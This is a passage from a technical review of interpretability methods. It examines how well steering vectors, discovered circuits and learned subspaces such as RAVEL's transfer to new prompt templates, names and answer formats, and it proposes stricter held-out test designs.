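The layout cancels within each pair because both prompts share it. The letter cancels only in the average over pairs, and only if the matching answer is (A) as often as it is (B). If the matching answer is always (A), then v = (2, 2, 0), which pushes the model towards "A" as strongly as towards the behaviour. If 60% of the matching answers are (A), the letter coordinate is 0.4.

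This example assumes that the effects of behaviour, letter and layout add up. If the model represents the behaviour differently in multiple-choice questions, that difference changes sign with the label, so it doesn't cancel. In the notation of the margin model, a vector extracted from one template is 2(μ + δ_g), so it contains that template's whole deviation, δ_g. Extracting from several templates averages their deviations, as it does for a mean-difference probe.

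### Why the leak differs from that of a probe

A steering vector of this kind is only an average, so it can't memorise its training prompts as a logistic-regression probe can. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that vectors from different random samples of 200 to 500 questions had cosine similarities above 0.99. The choice of questions within a dataset therefore matters little, and held-out questions in the same format are a weak test.

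The larger risk comes from the researcher's choices. Researchers typically choose the layer and steering strength by testing on questions in the extraction format, and they may drop behaviours that can't be steered in that format. They then measure the logits of the answer letters, the same letters that distinguished the prompts in each pair. A vector that only affects how the model picks letters in multiple-choice questions could do well at every stage.

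Carefully separating the questions doesn't remove this risk. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) removes duplicates and overlaps with the test set, then uses 50 questions for validation and another 50 for testing. Unlike Panickssery and colleagues' study, it doesn't reuse test questions to select layers, but all its questions still have the same format. The paper also adds a system prompt that discourages the behaviour, which makes the test harder. In this setting, its nonlinear method beat ordinary contrastive addition by 9 to 11 percentage points on three behaviours, so the choice of method can matter when instructions oppose the steering.

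### What happened when the instructions changed

Tan and colleagues' 2024 study, an early large test of how reliable steering vectors are, covered 40 datasets, mostly from a collection in which a language model had written 1,000 questions for each behaviour. They used 40% of each dataset for extracting vectors, 10% for validation and 50% for testing. They also balanced how often each letter was the answer matching the behaviour, and did the same for "Yes" and "No" where those were the answers.

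They steered Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. Steerability is the slope of a line fitted to the logit difference at these strengths. The slope is positive when the vector works as intended and negative when it has the opposite effect.

Steerability varied widely between questions about the same behaviour. In several datasets, almost half the questions had negative slopes. Although the training data was balanced, steerability often depended on which letter marked the answer matching the behaviour. Questions about accepting a neutral change of goals were easier to steer when that letter was B, while questions about the model's self-awareness were easier to steer when it was A. In some datasets, the letter and the choice of "Yes" or "No" explained much of the variation, but in others most of it was unexplained.

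When the matching answer is (A) on half the questions and (B) on the other half, averaging over them can hide a steering vector's bias towards one letter. Suppose steering raises the logit difference between the matching answer and the other answer by 0.5 because of the behaviour, but a bias towards A also adds 1 when the matching answer is (A) and subtracts 1 when it is (B). The logit difference then rises by 1.5 on half the questions and falls by 0.5 on the other half, but the average is still a rise of 0.5.

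Tan and colleagues then changed the instructions, either by replacing the standard system prompt or by putting a sentence such as "You believe you are being watched by humans" before the question. In two of the four tests, they extracted the vector under the standard prompt and tested it with an added sentence that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. In the other two, they extracted it under a system prompt that encouraged the behaviour and tested it with a user instruction that discouraged it, or the reverse.

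Datasets that were easy to steer in the original setting were usually easy to steer under new instructions, with a rank correlation of 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen. On average, steering was weaker under the new instructions, especially for Qwen. The correlations don't measure this drop, because they would be the same if every vector lost half its effect.

A more useful measure in the paper is relative steerability, which is the steerability of the transferred vector divided by that of a vector extracted under the new instructions. This ratio accounts for settings that are hard to steer with any vector. It tended to be lower when the new instructions had changed the model's unsteered answers more, but the correlations were weak (−0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen). Even a weak relationship matters in practice, because people often use steering to produce behaviour that a model would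 not otherwise show.

All four tests kept the multiple-choice questions and still measured which answer letter the model chose. They therefore provide evidence about how the vectors work with new instructions, but little evidence about new question formats.

### Seven ways to extract the same vector

Braun and colleagues changed the extraction prompts but kept the test format fixed. They varied whether the prompt ended with an answer letter, included an instruction for or against the behaviour, or began with five worked examples. The two prompts in a pair had to differ in at least one of these ways, which left seven combinations. Using Llama-2-7B-Chat, they extracted vectors for each combination from 250 questions in each of 36 datasets and tested them on 500 other questions.

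| Vectors compared | Range of cosine similarities |
|---|---|
| All seven types | 0.07 to 0.86 |
| Both from prompts ending in an answer letter | 0.25 to 0.86 |
| Both from prompts without an answer letter | 0.32 to 0.44 |

The lowest similarities must come from comparing prompts that end in an answer letter with prompts that don't. Braun and colleagues suggest that choosing a letter and continuing after one require different computations. Sampling error can't explain the low values, because new samples of the same type gave almost identical vectors.

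All seven types of steering vector raised the average logit difference, and none was clearly best. The vectors may share a small component that affects the answer, or they may affect it in different ways. Because every test used the same format, the experiment can't show whether the parts specific to each type matter in other formats. Testing all seven vectors in several formats would show whether each works best in the format it came from.

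Overall, steering moved about a third of the test questions the wrong way. The share ranged from 29% to 43% across prompt types and from 3% to 50% across datasets. If the effects within a dataset were normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation s, this share would be Φ(−m/s), and a share of one third would mean an average effect of only about 0.43 standard deviations. This is a rough guide, because Tan and colleagues found that the effects can have two peaks. Steering can also move a question the wrong way without changing the model's answer, for example by lowering the logit difference from 6 to 5.8.

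Steering worked better on datasets where the differences from individual pairs pointed in similar directions. Researchers can check this before testing the vector, by computing the cosine similarity between each pair's difference and v. In the six datasets hardest to steer, the average effect was negative for some prompt types, and steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about half the questions.

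The check doesn't show whether the vector will work in another format, because the pairs may share a direction specific to the template. A related thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), keeps training and test questions separate but makes a suitably narrow claim, describing the result as an estimate of performance on questions from the same distribution.

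### New topics and genres

*On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) argues that a model's behaviour does not determine a unique steering vector. Adding αv to an activation changes the output logits by about αJv when α is small, where J is the matrix of the logits' derivatives with respect to that activation. If another direction u satisfies Ju = 0, then steering with v and with v + u has about the same effect. But J depends on the prompt, so the two vectors can be indistinguishable in the template used for extraction and have very different effects in a new one.

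The revised version of the paper uses 50 held-out prompts, including some like those used for extraction, some on new topics and some in new genres. Testing on new genres is useful because genre can vary along with the behaviour in the extraction prompts. In one pair for formality, the formal prompt asks for a professional email about quarterly performance, while the informal one asks for a text to a friend, so the steering vector v may partly represent the difference between emails and text messages. The paper's earlier version avoided this by asking for a "message" about the same topic in both prompts.

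The experiment compares v with v plus a random perpendicular vector, which tests whether the two have similar effects in each condition. This doesn't measure how well steering transfers, because the effects could be similar even if neither vector had much effect in a new genre. To measure transfer, one would compare formality with and without v on each kind of prompt.

The main experiment in the earlier version scored formality, politeness and humour mostly by counting typical words. With ten random vectors per trait, steering with a perpendicular vector alone gave 95.9% to 100.6% of the score obtained with v. Venkatesh and Kurapath take this as evidence that the vectors are equivalent. A simpler explanation is that neither v nor the perpendicular vectors changed the score much, in which case we can learn little about steering from the comparison.

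### New templates and free generation

No published study appears to compare random and template-held-out splits directly for contrastive activation addition. The closest comparison is in *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), which studies function vectors. Researchers extract these vectors from prompts that demonstrate a task, such as giving the opposite of a word, and add them to a model's activations to make it perform that task. *Steerable but Not Decodable* tested vectors on the template they came from and on other templates, covering all 56 ordered pairs of different templates from a set of eight. The table shows accuracy on four tasks for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B.

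| Task | Same template | Other templates | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.738 | 0.744 | +0.007 |
| Synonyms | 0.357 | 0.316 | −0.041 |
| Capitals of countries | 0.665 | 0.632 | −0.033 |
| English to Spanish | 0.833 | 0.656 | −0.176 |

Most of the losses are small, which is evidence that some steering directions work across wordings. But the comparison includes only tasks where steering worked in the original template. Each vector also comes from a single template, whereas the extraction set in a random split would usually include all eight.

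The paper attributes the large drop for Spanish to a few templates that produced weak vectors. If both scores average over the same source templates, a weak vector should lower both. It can increase the drop only if it works better on its own template than on others, which is a form of template dependence.

Free generation changes both the template and the outcome. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) applied settings for contrastive activation addition from multiple-choice questions, unchanged, to free answers. The table gives the average score for each behaviour.

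| Behaviour | Negative steering | No steering | Positive steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | About 2.08 | 1.86 | About 2.08 |

Only sycophancy changed as intended under both positive and negative steering. Positive steering slightly reduced refusal, and steering in either direction increased hallucination. The hallucination vector may simply disrupt the model's writing. Comparing it with a random vector of the same length could help test this. The paper also removed 12 of 288 matched sets of answers because at least one answer in each did not end within 4,096 tokens. All 12 came from Llama 3.1 under negative refusal steering or positive hallucination steering. Removing them leaves a serious side effect of steering out of the scores, so readers also need the number of sets removed.

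Free-form answers also make it harder to extract a vector because they have no single answer token. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) considers extracting it just before the answer begins, at the answer's last token, or as an average over all the answer's tokens. The first option reflects what the model is about to write, while the other two also reflect what it has written. Each choice may therefore produce a different vector, much as adding the answer letter did in Braun and colleagues' experiment.

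The best layer may depend on the prompt too. Tan and colleagues found nearly the same best layer across many multiple-choice datasets. But in *Where to Steer* (2026), choosing a layer separately for each prompt outperformed using a fixed layer in almost all tests of free generation with changed system and user prompts. A layer that works for many behaviours in one format may be a poor choice in another.

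### A test plan for steering vectors

A researcher can reduce these problems by using different templates and questions for extraction, selection and testing. The plan below uses 12 templates and 600 questions about one behaviour.

| Stage | Templates | Questions | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 6 | 300 | Compute a vector for each candidate layer |
| Selection | 3 others | 100 others | Choose the layer and strength |
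| Test | 3 others | 200 others | Measure the effect with all choices fixed |
| Free generation | No answer options | The same 200 test questions | Check whether the behaviour itself changes |

The templates should differ in how the model gives its answer. If extraction uses the letters A and B, some test templates could use numbers, "Yes" and "No", or complete sentences. The researcher should decide which behaviours to report before seeing any test results, and should balance the position of the matching answer in every template.

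Two more measurements would provide the missing comparison of splits. Testing the vector on the 200 test questions in the six extraction templates approximates the result of a random split over templates. Extracting a second vector from the three test templates, using the 300 extraction questions, shows how much steering is possible in those templates. Suppose the original vector raises the logit difference by 1.2 in the extraction templates and by 0.6 in the test templates, where the second vector raises it by 0.8. The original vector's effect is halved in the test templates, but it is still 75% of the second vector's effect there.

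Researchers should not choose the layer and strength by average effect alone, because a very strong vector can raise the average while moving many prompts the wrong way or damaging the text. They can set limits on both problems and choose the layer and strength with the largest average effect within those limits. If only a few templates are available, rotating them through the three stages with nested selection uses them more efficiently.

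For each test template, a paper should report the steering vector's average effect and the share of prompts it moved the wrong way, with separate figures for each position of the matching answer. The interval around the overall average should account for clustering by template.

Free answers vary from one sample to the next, so some will seem to move the wrong way by chance. Generating several answers per prompt, with v and with a random vector of the same length, shows how many such changes to expect. The person or model scoring the answers should not be told which were steered. Answers that never end should count as failures.

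The test should also include prompts where the behaviour is not relevant, as *AutoLexSteer* does for refusal and sycophancy. A refusal vector that makes the model reject harmful requests is much less useful if it also makes the model reject ordinary ones.

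## Testing circuits and intervention subspaces on new templates and names

A circuit found on one template usually works with new names in that template, but often does worse on other templates. In a 2026 study of 136 pairs of prompt variants, each variant's circuit worked on the other variant in only 43 pairs. For learned subspaces, the main benchmark tests new entities and new templates separately, but has no random split for comparison.

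### How researchers score the parts of a circuit

The indirect-object prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" has slots for two names, a place and an object. Researchers call its name order ABBA, where A is the indirect object (Mary), B is the subject (John) and the last A is the answer. Swapping the first two names gives the BABA prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is still Mary, but hers is now the second name. A researcher who used only ABBA prompts couldn't tell a circuit that finds the unrepeated name from one that copies the first name.

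Wang and colleagues found their circuit largely by hand. Newer methods treat the model as a network whose nodes are attention heads and other components, and score each connection (edge) between them:

1. Write a corrupted version of each prompt by replacing the second "John" with a third name, such as "Sam". No name is repeated now, so nothing marks Mary as a better answer than John.
2. Run the model on the clean and corrupted prompts and record the activations.
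3. Estimate how much the logit difference between Mary and John would change if one edge carried its corrupted activation.
4. Average each edge's score over all the prompts and keep the highest-scoring edges.
5. Test this circuit by running the clean prompts with every other edge fixed at its corrupted activation.

Step 3 is slow if the researcher replaces one edge at a time, since GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges and an 8-billion-parameter model has about a million. Edge attribution patching estimates the effects of all edges at once. For each edge, it multiplies the difference between the clean and corrupted activations by the gradient of the logit difference. A more accurate version, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several steps between the corrupted and clean inputs.

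Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, define faithfulness as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅)),

where m is the logit difference, G is the full model, C is the circuit, and ∅ is the model with every edge corrupted. A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means that it does no better than the corrupted model. This definition follows earlier work, including MIB (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods.

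The faithfulness score can exceed 1 or fall below 0, and it becomes unstable when corruption barely changes the logit difference. Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 for the full model, 0.5 for the corrupted one and 2.9 for the circuit. Faithfulness is then 2.4/3.0 = 0.8. If these values are 1.2, 0.9 and 1.5 on a new template, the circuit is only 0.3 logits away from the full model, but its faithfulness is 0.6/0.3 = 2. A paper that tests new templates should therefore also report the three logit differences.

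### What new names in an old frame can show

Circuit discovery averages over prompts, so it is unlikely to overfit to particular names. Suppose an edge's score is the sum of a part that depends on the template and a part that varies across names with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging over 600 prompts reduces the standard error due to names to about 0.04. New names in the same template leave the template's part unchanged, so the circuit should score about the same.

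A test on new names can still show that the researcher used too few prompts or that a few unusual names dominated the average. But it will not show whether the circuit depends on the position of the names or the wording of the sentence.

Rai and colleagues measured how much faithfulness varies between test samples from one variant. They resampled the 200 test prompts with replacement to get two independent samples, compared their scores, and repeated this 2,000 times. The 95th percentile of the differences, the "noise floor", had a median of 5.6 percentage points across 49 combinations of model and variant. A test on fresh prompts from the same frame mostly measures variation of this size.

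The edges in the circuit are less stable than its faithfulness score. Rai and colleagues compared circuits from separate halves of one variant using the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either. The value was 0.58, so two circuits of equal size would share about 73% of their edges. Similar faithfulness on two samples is therefore weak evidence that both would yield the same edges.

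Some benchmarks, including MIB, keep a test set private. This stops researchers from tuning their methods on the test prompts, but a private set tests new wordings only if its prompts use templates missing from the public data.

### The GPT-2 circuit on longer prompts

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested Wang and colleagues' circuit on prompts where the algorithm attributed to it should fail. That algorithm finds all the names, removes the repeated one and outputs the remaining one.

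The first variant, DoubleIO, repeats the indirect object by inserting "Mary was happy" just before John gives the drink. Both names appear twice, so the algorithm has no name left to output. TripleIO adds another sentence about Mary, so her name appears more often than John's. Nainani and colleagues generated 200 prompts for each variant.

| Measure | Original | DoubleIO | TripleIO |
|---|---|---|---|
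| Logit difference, full model | 3.484 | 2.118 | 1.227 |
| Logit difference, circuit | 3.119 | 2.722 | 3.174 |
| Circuit divided by model | 0.895 | 1.285 | 2.586 |

The circuit transfers very well if judged by whether it still gives the right answer. But it becomes a worse explanation of the model with each added sentence, because the model's preference for Mary weakens and the circuit's does not.

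The cause is how researchers test the circuit. Wang and colleagues specified which token positions feed each group of heads. The heads that detect repeated names receive input from the second "John", and the test replaces the paths from other positions with averages. This removes little that matters in the original prompts, because only John is repeated. In DoubleIO, it hides the repetition of Mary. The circuit therefore suppresses John every time, while one of the corresponding heads in the full model divides its attention between John and the second Mary.

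Nainani and colleagues call this "S2 Hacking", after the second occurrence of the subject. The circuit's connections encoded the right answer because they were based on the original template, so testing more names in that template would not have exposed the problem.

They also discovered new circuits on the two variants. Both reused every component of the original circuit and added connections from the extra words. Edge overlap with the original was 92% for DoubleIO and 85% for TripleIO, so the components generalised better than the original choice of connections. Counting only shared components would have hidden the failure.

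### Circuits discovered on one variant and tested on another

Rai and colleagues ran a broader test on GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks and used 600 prompts to discover each circuit and 200 to test it. The table shows the faithfulness of GPT-2's indirect-object circuits, each of which keeps the top 5% of edges (about 1,600). Rows list the discovery prompts and columns list the test prompts.

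| Discovered on | ABBA | BABA | Both orders | Extra sentence | Passive | Three people | Letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABBA | **0.59** | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| BABA | 0.55 | **0.85** | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Both orders | 0.40 | 0.76 | **0.73** | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Extra sentence | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.55 | **0.56** | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Passive | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.37 | **0.52** | 0.36 | 0.58 |
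| Three people | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.68 | **0.56** | 0.61 |
| Letters | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.67 | **0.83** |

"Passive" prompts end in "John was given drink by", and "letters" prompts replace names with "Person X" and "Person Y". The extra sentence, "Mary was talking on the phone", repeats the indirect object, "Mary", as in DoubleIO.

Comparing a circuit's scores along a row can be misleading, because the two circuits score differently on their own prompts. The BABA circuit falls from 0.85 on its own prompts to 0.55 on ABBA prompts, but it nearly matches the 0.59 scored by the circuit discovered on those prompts. The ABBA circuit falls only from 0.59 to 0.52 on BABA prompts, but this is well below the BABA circuit's 0.85.

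Rai and colleagues therefore compare scores within a column. They count a transfer as a failure if the transferred circuit scores lower than the test variant's own circuit by more than the noise floor. By this measure, the BABA circuit transfers to ABBA, but not vice versa.

The comparison is unreliable when the test variant's own circuit is poor. On passive prompts, the BABA circuit scores 0.85 and the passive circuit 0.52. Discovery on passive prompts evidently missed a much better circuit of about the same size, so another circuit could pass this test with a rather poor score.

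The circuit for both name orders scores 0.61 on prompts with the extra sentence, well below the 1.285 that Nainani and colleagues found for DoubleIO. The two studies define faithfulness differently. Rai and colleagues' circuits also include or exclude each component at all positions together, so their test doesn't cut off the second "Mary" in the same way. This probably explains why their circuit doesn't outperform the model.

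The next table gives the results for all four tasks. In entity binding, the model reads which object is in which box and then names the contents of one box. In sequence completion, it continues a repeated series of words.

| Task | Pairs | Transfer both ways | Transfer one way | Transfer neither way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
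| Arithmetic | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Rewording a prompt doesn't always affect how well a circuit works. Llama's circuits for "What is the addition of 20 and 40?" and "How much is 20 plus 40?" scored between 0.96 and 1.01 on each other's prompts. Position mattered much more in entity binding. Qwen's circuit for questions about the first of eight boxes scored 0.27 on questions about the eighth, compared with 0.93 for the eighth box's own circuit. These prompts share a sentence frame, so splitting by wording alone would not have revealed the dependence on position.

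Rai and colleagues treat failure in both directions as their strongest evidence that two variants rely on different mechanisms. The switch from names to letters failed in both directions in all three models, but it changes both the entities and the frame, because the prompt also gains the word "Person". A crossed hold-out would separate the two effects.

The noise floor may also be too low. It measures variation from resampling the test prompts while keeping the circuit fixed, but discovery on another half of the data would change about a quarter of the circuit's edges. In three of the seven pairs that failed both ways, the smaller shortfall exceeded the floor by only 0.6 to 2.0 points. To account for variation in discovery, one could discover several circuits on separate samples of each variant and compare the losses between variants with the losses between samples of the same variant.

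### When a pooled score hides a template

In many experiments, researchers find a circuit using prompts from several templates, then test it on a random sample of the same mixture. A high score on such a test doesn't show that the model uses one mechanism for all the templates.

Rai and colleagues showed this by mixing prompts from different tasks. GPT-2's circuit for sequence completion scored −0.47 on the indirect-object task, and its indirect-object circuit scored 0.24 on sequence completion. A circuit discovered on an equal mix of prompts from the two tasks scored 0.63 on both, even though it was no larger than the single-task circuits.

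The mixed circuit appears to combine parts of the other two. Of its edges, 27% were in both task circuits, 39% only in the indirect-object circuit, 32% only in the sequence-completion circuit and 2% in neither. A circuit could similarly combine separate routes for each template used in discovery. It could then score well on a random split but might lack the route that a new template needs.

Mixing does not always produce this result. With the simpler attribution method, Llama's circuit for a mixture of arithmetic and entity binding scored 0.71 on arithmetic but only 0.08 on entity binding. The share of each task also matters. In GPT-2, the mixed circuit reached 88% of the indirect-object circuit's score when the indirect-object task made up 30% of the discovery prompts, and matched that circuit's score at 40%. A template that supplies one prompt in fifteen may have much less influence.

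A pooled faithfulness score can also weight the test templates unequally. In the GPT-2 matrix, the circuit discovered on both name orders scores 0.76 on BABA prompts and 0.40 on ABBA prompts, but 0.73 on the two pooled. For all seven circuits, the pooled score is within 0.03 of the BABA score. ABBA prompts therefore seem to have little effect on the pooled score, either because there are few of them or because corruption changes their logit differences less.

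The second explanation is possible because pooled faithfulness averages the effects across prompts before dividing. Suppose two templates have equally many prompts, and corruption lowers the logit difference by 4 in the first and by 1 in the second. A circuit that recovers 90% of the first effect and none of the second has a pooled faithfulness of 3.6/5 = 0.72, while averaging the two templates' scores gives 0.45.

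In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) nevertheless recommend averaging before dividing, because a single prompt with a tiny effect can otherwise dominate the result. For one prompt, faithfulness was 0.267 away from 1 with a 31-edge circuit, but about 80 away with a larger circuit. A reasonable compromise is to average before dividing within each template and report every template's score.

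### Different circuits for different templates

Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each prompt and asked whether prompts from the same template had similar circuits. They developed a variant of EAP-IG called CEAP, which weights each step's gradient by how much the edge's activation changes during that step. When they drew new prompts from one template, CEAP's circuits were usually more stable than EAP-IG's and never less stable. They then applied CEAP to 1,000 prompts per task.

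On subject-verb agreement, where the model has to choose a singular or plural verb, the templates fell into two groups based on their circuits in GPT-2 small. Circuits overlapped substantially within a group but shared almost no edges across groups. Wu and colleagues also found that circuits varied with the template on the indirect-object task and on a task about years, in both GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. They conclude that finding one comprehensive circuit for a task may be impossible, since people can express the task in countless templates.

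The evidence for this is weaker on the indirect-object task than on verb agreement. The indirect-object task has 14 templates, which combine seven wordings with the two name orders. Wu and colleagues used GPT-2 circuits with 6,000 edges, about 20% of the model's edges, but the average distance between faithfulness and 1 still exceeded 0.2. Prompts with small effects may have raised this average, but some of the compared circuits may be poor explanations of their own prompts.

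The agreement templates differ in the position of the changed noun as well as in wording. In "The senators like to watch television shows and", the corrupted prompt changes the first noun, and the model has to carry its number to the end of the prompt. In "The teachers the parent", the corrupted prompt changes the last word, so the information is already where the model predicts the verb. Very different edges would be unsurprising even if the model uses the same representation of singular and plural in both templates. Templates that place the changed noun in the same position would better test whether wording alone matters.

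Wu and colleagues give an example of a circuit that fails to transfer from one prompt to another. For "The teachers the parent", the full model gives the correct singular verbs 0.12 more probability than plural ones. The difference is 0.07 with the prompt's own circuit and −0.22 with the circuit from the "senators" prompt. Wu and colleagues interpret the negative value as the "senators" circuit pushing the model in the wrong direction.

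The negative difference might instead mean that the transferred circuit does very little. Every edge outside the circuit carries its activation from the corrupted prompt, "The teachers the parents", which should favour plural verbs, so an empty circuit would probably also give a negative difference. Telling these possibilities apart requires the result with all edges corrupted.

One possible remedy is to train models with mostly zero weights, in the hope that they will reuse one compact circuit. Wu and colleagues tested this on code models. For choosing the right closing quotation mark, the average overlap between circuits from different templates was 0.37 in an ordinary model and 0.31 in the sparse model with the closest test loss. For predicting what follows "else" or "elif", both values were 0.39. These comparisons provide no evidence that sparsity made the models share circuits across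 templates.

Low overlap and poor transfer are also different findings. Across Rai and colleagues' pairs, the median Jaccard index was 0.54 when transfer worked both ways and 0.55 when it worked one way. It was 0.45 when transfer failed both ways, still far above the 0.026 expected for random circuits of that size. Researchers therefore need to test a circuit on the new template as well as comparing its edges.

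### Narrowing the claim

Researchers have proposed several ways to respond when one circuit doesn't explain a whole task. Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts that seem to use similar mechanisms and finding a circuit for each group. Their method, DCD-Cluster, lists the edges that matter most for each prompt, compresses each list to 20 numbers and clusters the prompts. It assigns prompts to clusters without using the variant labels, but for mixtures within one task, the researchers set the number of clusters to the number of variants.

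For all seven pairs that transferred in neither direction, the method put most prompts from the two variants in different clusters. In four of the seven, the resulting circuits clearly worked on different variants, compared with two of the seven when prompts were grouped at random. For pairs that transferred one way or both ways, the clusters were not consistently more informative than random groups.

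The clusters also don't solve the problem of unseen templates. Rai and colleagues drew the discovery and test prompts from the same mixture of variants, and they note that it is unclear how to assign a new prompt to a cluster. If a researcher tries every circuit and keeps the most faithful one, seven clusters allow seven attempts at each prompt. A fair test would need a rule for choosing the circuit before measuring its faithfulness.

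Franco and colleagues (2026) propose explaining individual prompts. Rai and colleagues describe this approach as finding circuits for specific prompts and then looking for representative circuits. A circuit for one prompt doesn't need to be tested on others if the researcher claims nothing about them, but calling it representative is a claim about similar prompts and needs to be tested on held-out data.

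Researchers can also limit the claim to the template. This is reasonable for a program that always uses the same template, but it gives little basis for predicting what will happen on a new prompt. Wu and colleagues regard this as a serious problem for using circuits to control models.

They suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit. A claim about the circuit could then become impossible to disprove, because a researcher can say that any prompt on which the circuit fails belongs to another task. To avoid this, the researcher needs to specify in advance which prompts belong to the task, for instance by their syntax or by the position of the names.

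Wu and colleagues' 14 indirect-object templates could support a stricter test. Each of the seven wordings appears in both name orders, so the researcher should hold out both versions of a wording together. A second circuit, discovered on separate prompts with the held-out wording, would show how faithful a circuit can be on that wording. Using different names in the discovery and test prompts would hold out names as well as wordings, making this a crossed hold-out. Because five of the seven wordings start with "Then, [A] and [B]", good results would still support only a claim about closely related sentences.

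### Learning a subspace from swaps

Distributed alignment search, the method from Geiger and colleagues, learns which part of the activations to swap between a base and a source prompt. If b and s are their activations and R is a matrix with k perpendicular columns of length 1, the base's new activation is

b + RRᵀ(s − b).

The product RRᵀ(s − b) is the part of s − b that lies in the subspace. Training adjusts R. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that produce the predicted answer.

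For the indirect-object task, one possible hypothesis is that a subspace stores the position of the answer. In the base prompt, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the answer is the first name. In the source prompt, "When Tom and Anna went to the store, Tom gave a drink to", the answer is the second name. Swapping the subspace's value from the source into the base should change the answer to "John", the base's second name, if the subspace stores position, or to "Anna" if it stores the name itself.

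The templates determine whether the test can distinguish these hypotheses. If all prompts are ABBA, the answer is always the first name, so the position hypothesis predicts that no swap will change the answer. A subspace with no effect would score 100% on the prompts the model answers correctly. If half the prompts are ABBA and half BABA, such a subspace would still score about 50% on randomly drawn pairs. Researchers should therefore report accuracy separately for swaps that are supposed to change the answer.

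A learned subspace can also fit its training data more closely than a mean-difference vector can. In Llama2-7B, each activation has 4,096 coordinates, so a subspace with 4% as many dimensions is learned as a matrix with 164 columns and about 670,000 weights. With that many weights, training may find directions that work for the training entities but not for others. New names are therefore a harder test for subspaces than for circuits based on average edge scores.

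### New entities and new templates in RAVEL

RAVEL, the benchmark by Huang and colleagues, tests whether a subspace can change one attribute of an entity without changing the others. Besides cities, it covers 928 Nobel laureates, 986 verbs, 563 physical objects and 799 occupations, with 50 to 100 templates per type. Its Entity setting tests on held-out entities and its Context setting on held-out templates, both using the 50/25/25 split given earlier. The Entity setting uses 1,776 cities for training and 888 each for development and testing. The Context setting splits the templates separately for each attribute. Cities have six attributes, such as country and language, with an average of 25 templates each.

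Huang and colleagues measure "Cause", the share of swaps that change the target attribute to the source's value, and "Iso", the share that leave the other attributes unchanged. The disentanglement score is the average of the two.

The table gives this score in percent for Llama2-7B.

| Method | How it finds the feature | Entity | Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full replacement | Swaps the whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
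| Principal components | Directions of greatest variation | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Learned features, few active at once | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial linear probe | Directions that reveal the attribute | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Binary masking | Selected neurons, trained on swaps | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Distributed alignment search | Subspace, trained on swaps | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task masking | Also trained to preserve other attributes | 53.7 | 53.9 |
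| Multi-task alignment search | Also trained to preserve other attributes | 60.1 | 65.6 |

A swap that did nothing would score about 50%, because Cause would be near 0 and Iso near 100% on prompts the model answers correctly. Several methods score below this, including the sparse autoencoder at 48.6%, so its score doesn't mean that it worked in almost half the cases. Readers need separate figures for Cause and Iso to see what a method does.

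The best method does 5.5 points better with new templates than with new entities. A likely explanation is that the Context setting lets the method train on every entity in the test. Differences in the test prompts probably don't explain the gap, because full replacement, which needs no training, scores 1 point lower with new templates. Huang and colleagues also found that multi-task alignment search didn't generalise to new entities in the early layers.

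For the other methods, the two settings differ by at most 2.4 points. Neither setting includes a score for familiar entities in familiar templates, so these results don't show how much, if at all, holding out entities or templates lowers the scores.

The scores may also be somewhat too high. Huang and colleagues tested each method at every layer and reported its highest score on the test data. They could have used the development set to choose the layer instead. The Context setting assigns templates at random, so close paraphrases could end up in both the training and test sets.

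RAVEL's data would allow a crossed test without any new prompts. The researcher could train on half the cities in half the templates, choose the layer on another quarter of each, and test on the remaining quarter of each. The test set would contain one sixteenth of all combinations, about 33,000 city prompts (888 cities × about 37 templates), before removing those the model answers wrongly. Holding out some training combinations would provide the missing score for familiar cities and templates.

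### High accuracy without a mechanism

Even perfect accuracy on held-out swaps doesn't prove that the model uses the hypothesised algorithm. Distributed alignment search only rotates the activations, but researchers can use non-linear maps instead. Sutter and colleagues (2025) used such maps in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* and reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on the indirect-object task with randomly initialised language models, which had learned nothing about the task.

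A sufficiently flexible map can carry out the algorithm itself. An untrained model's activations still carry information about which words are in the prompt. The map could learn to find the repeated name from that information and produce an activation that makes the remaining layers output the other name. The score would then show that the map and the model together can follow the algorithm, not that the model does so on its own.

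If the map had memorised the training prompts, it would have more trouble with held-out names or templates. But if it had learned a general way to find a repeated name, it could succeed on those too. A grouped split therefore tests how widely the result holds, but it can't determine whether the model or the map performs the computation.

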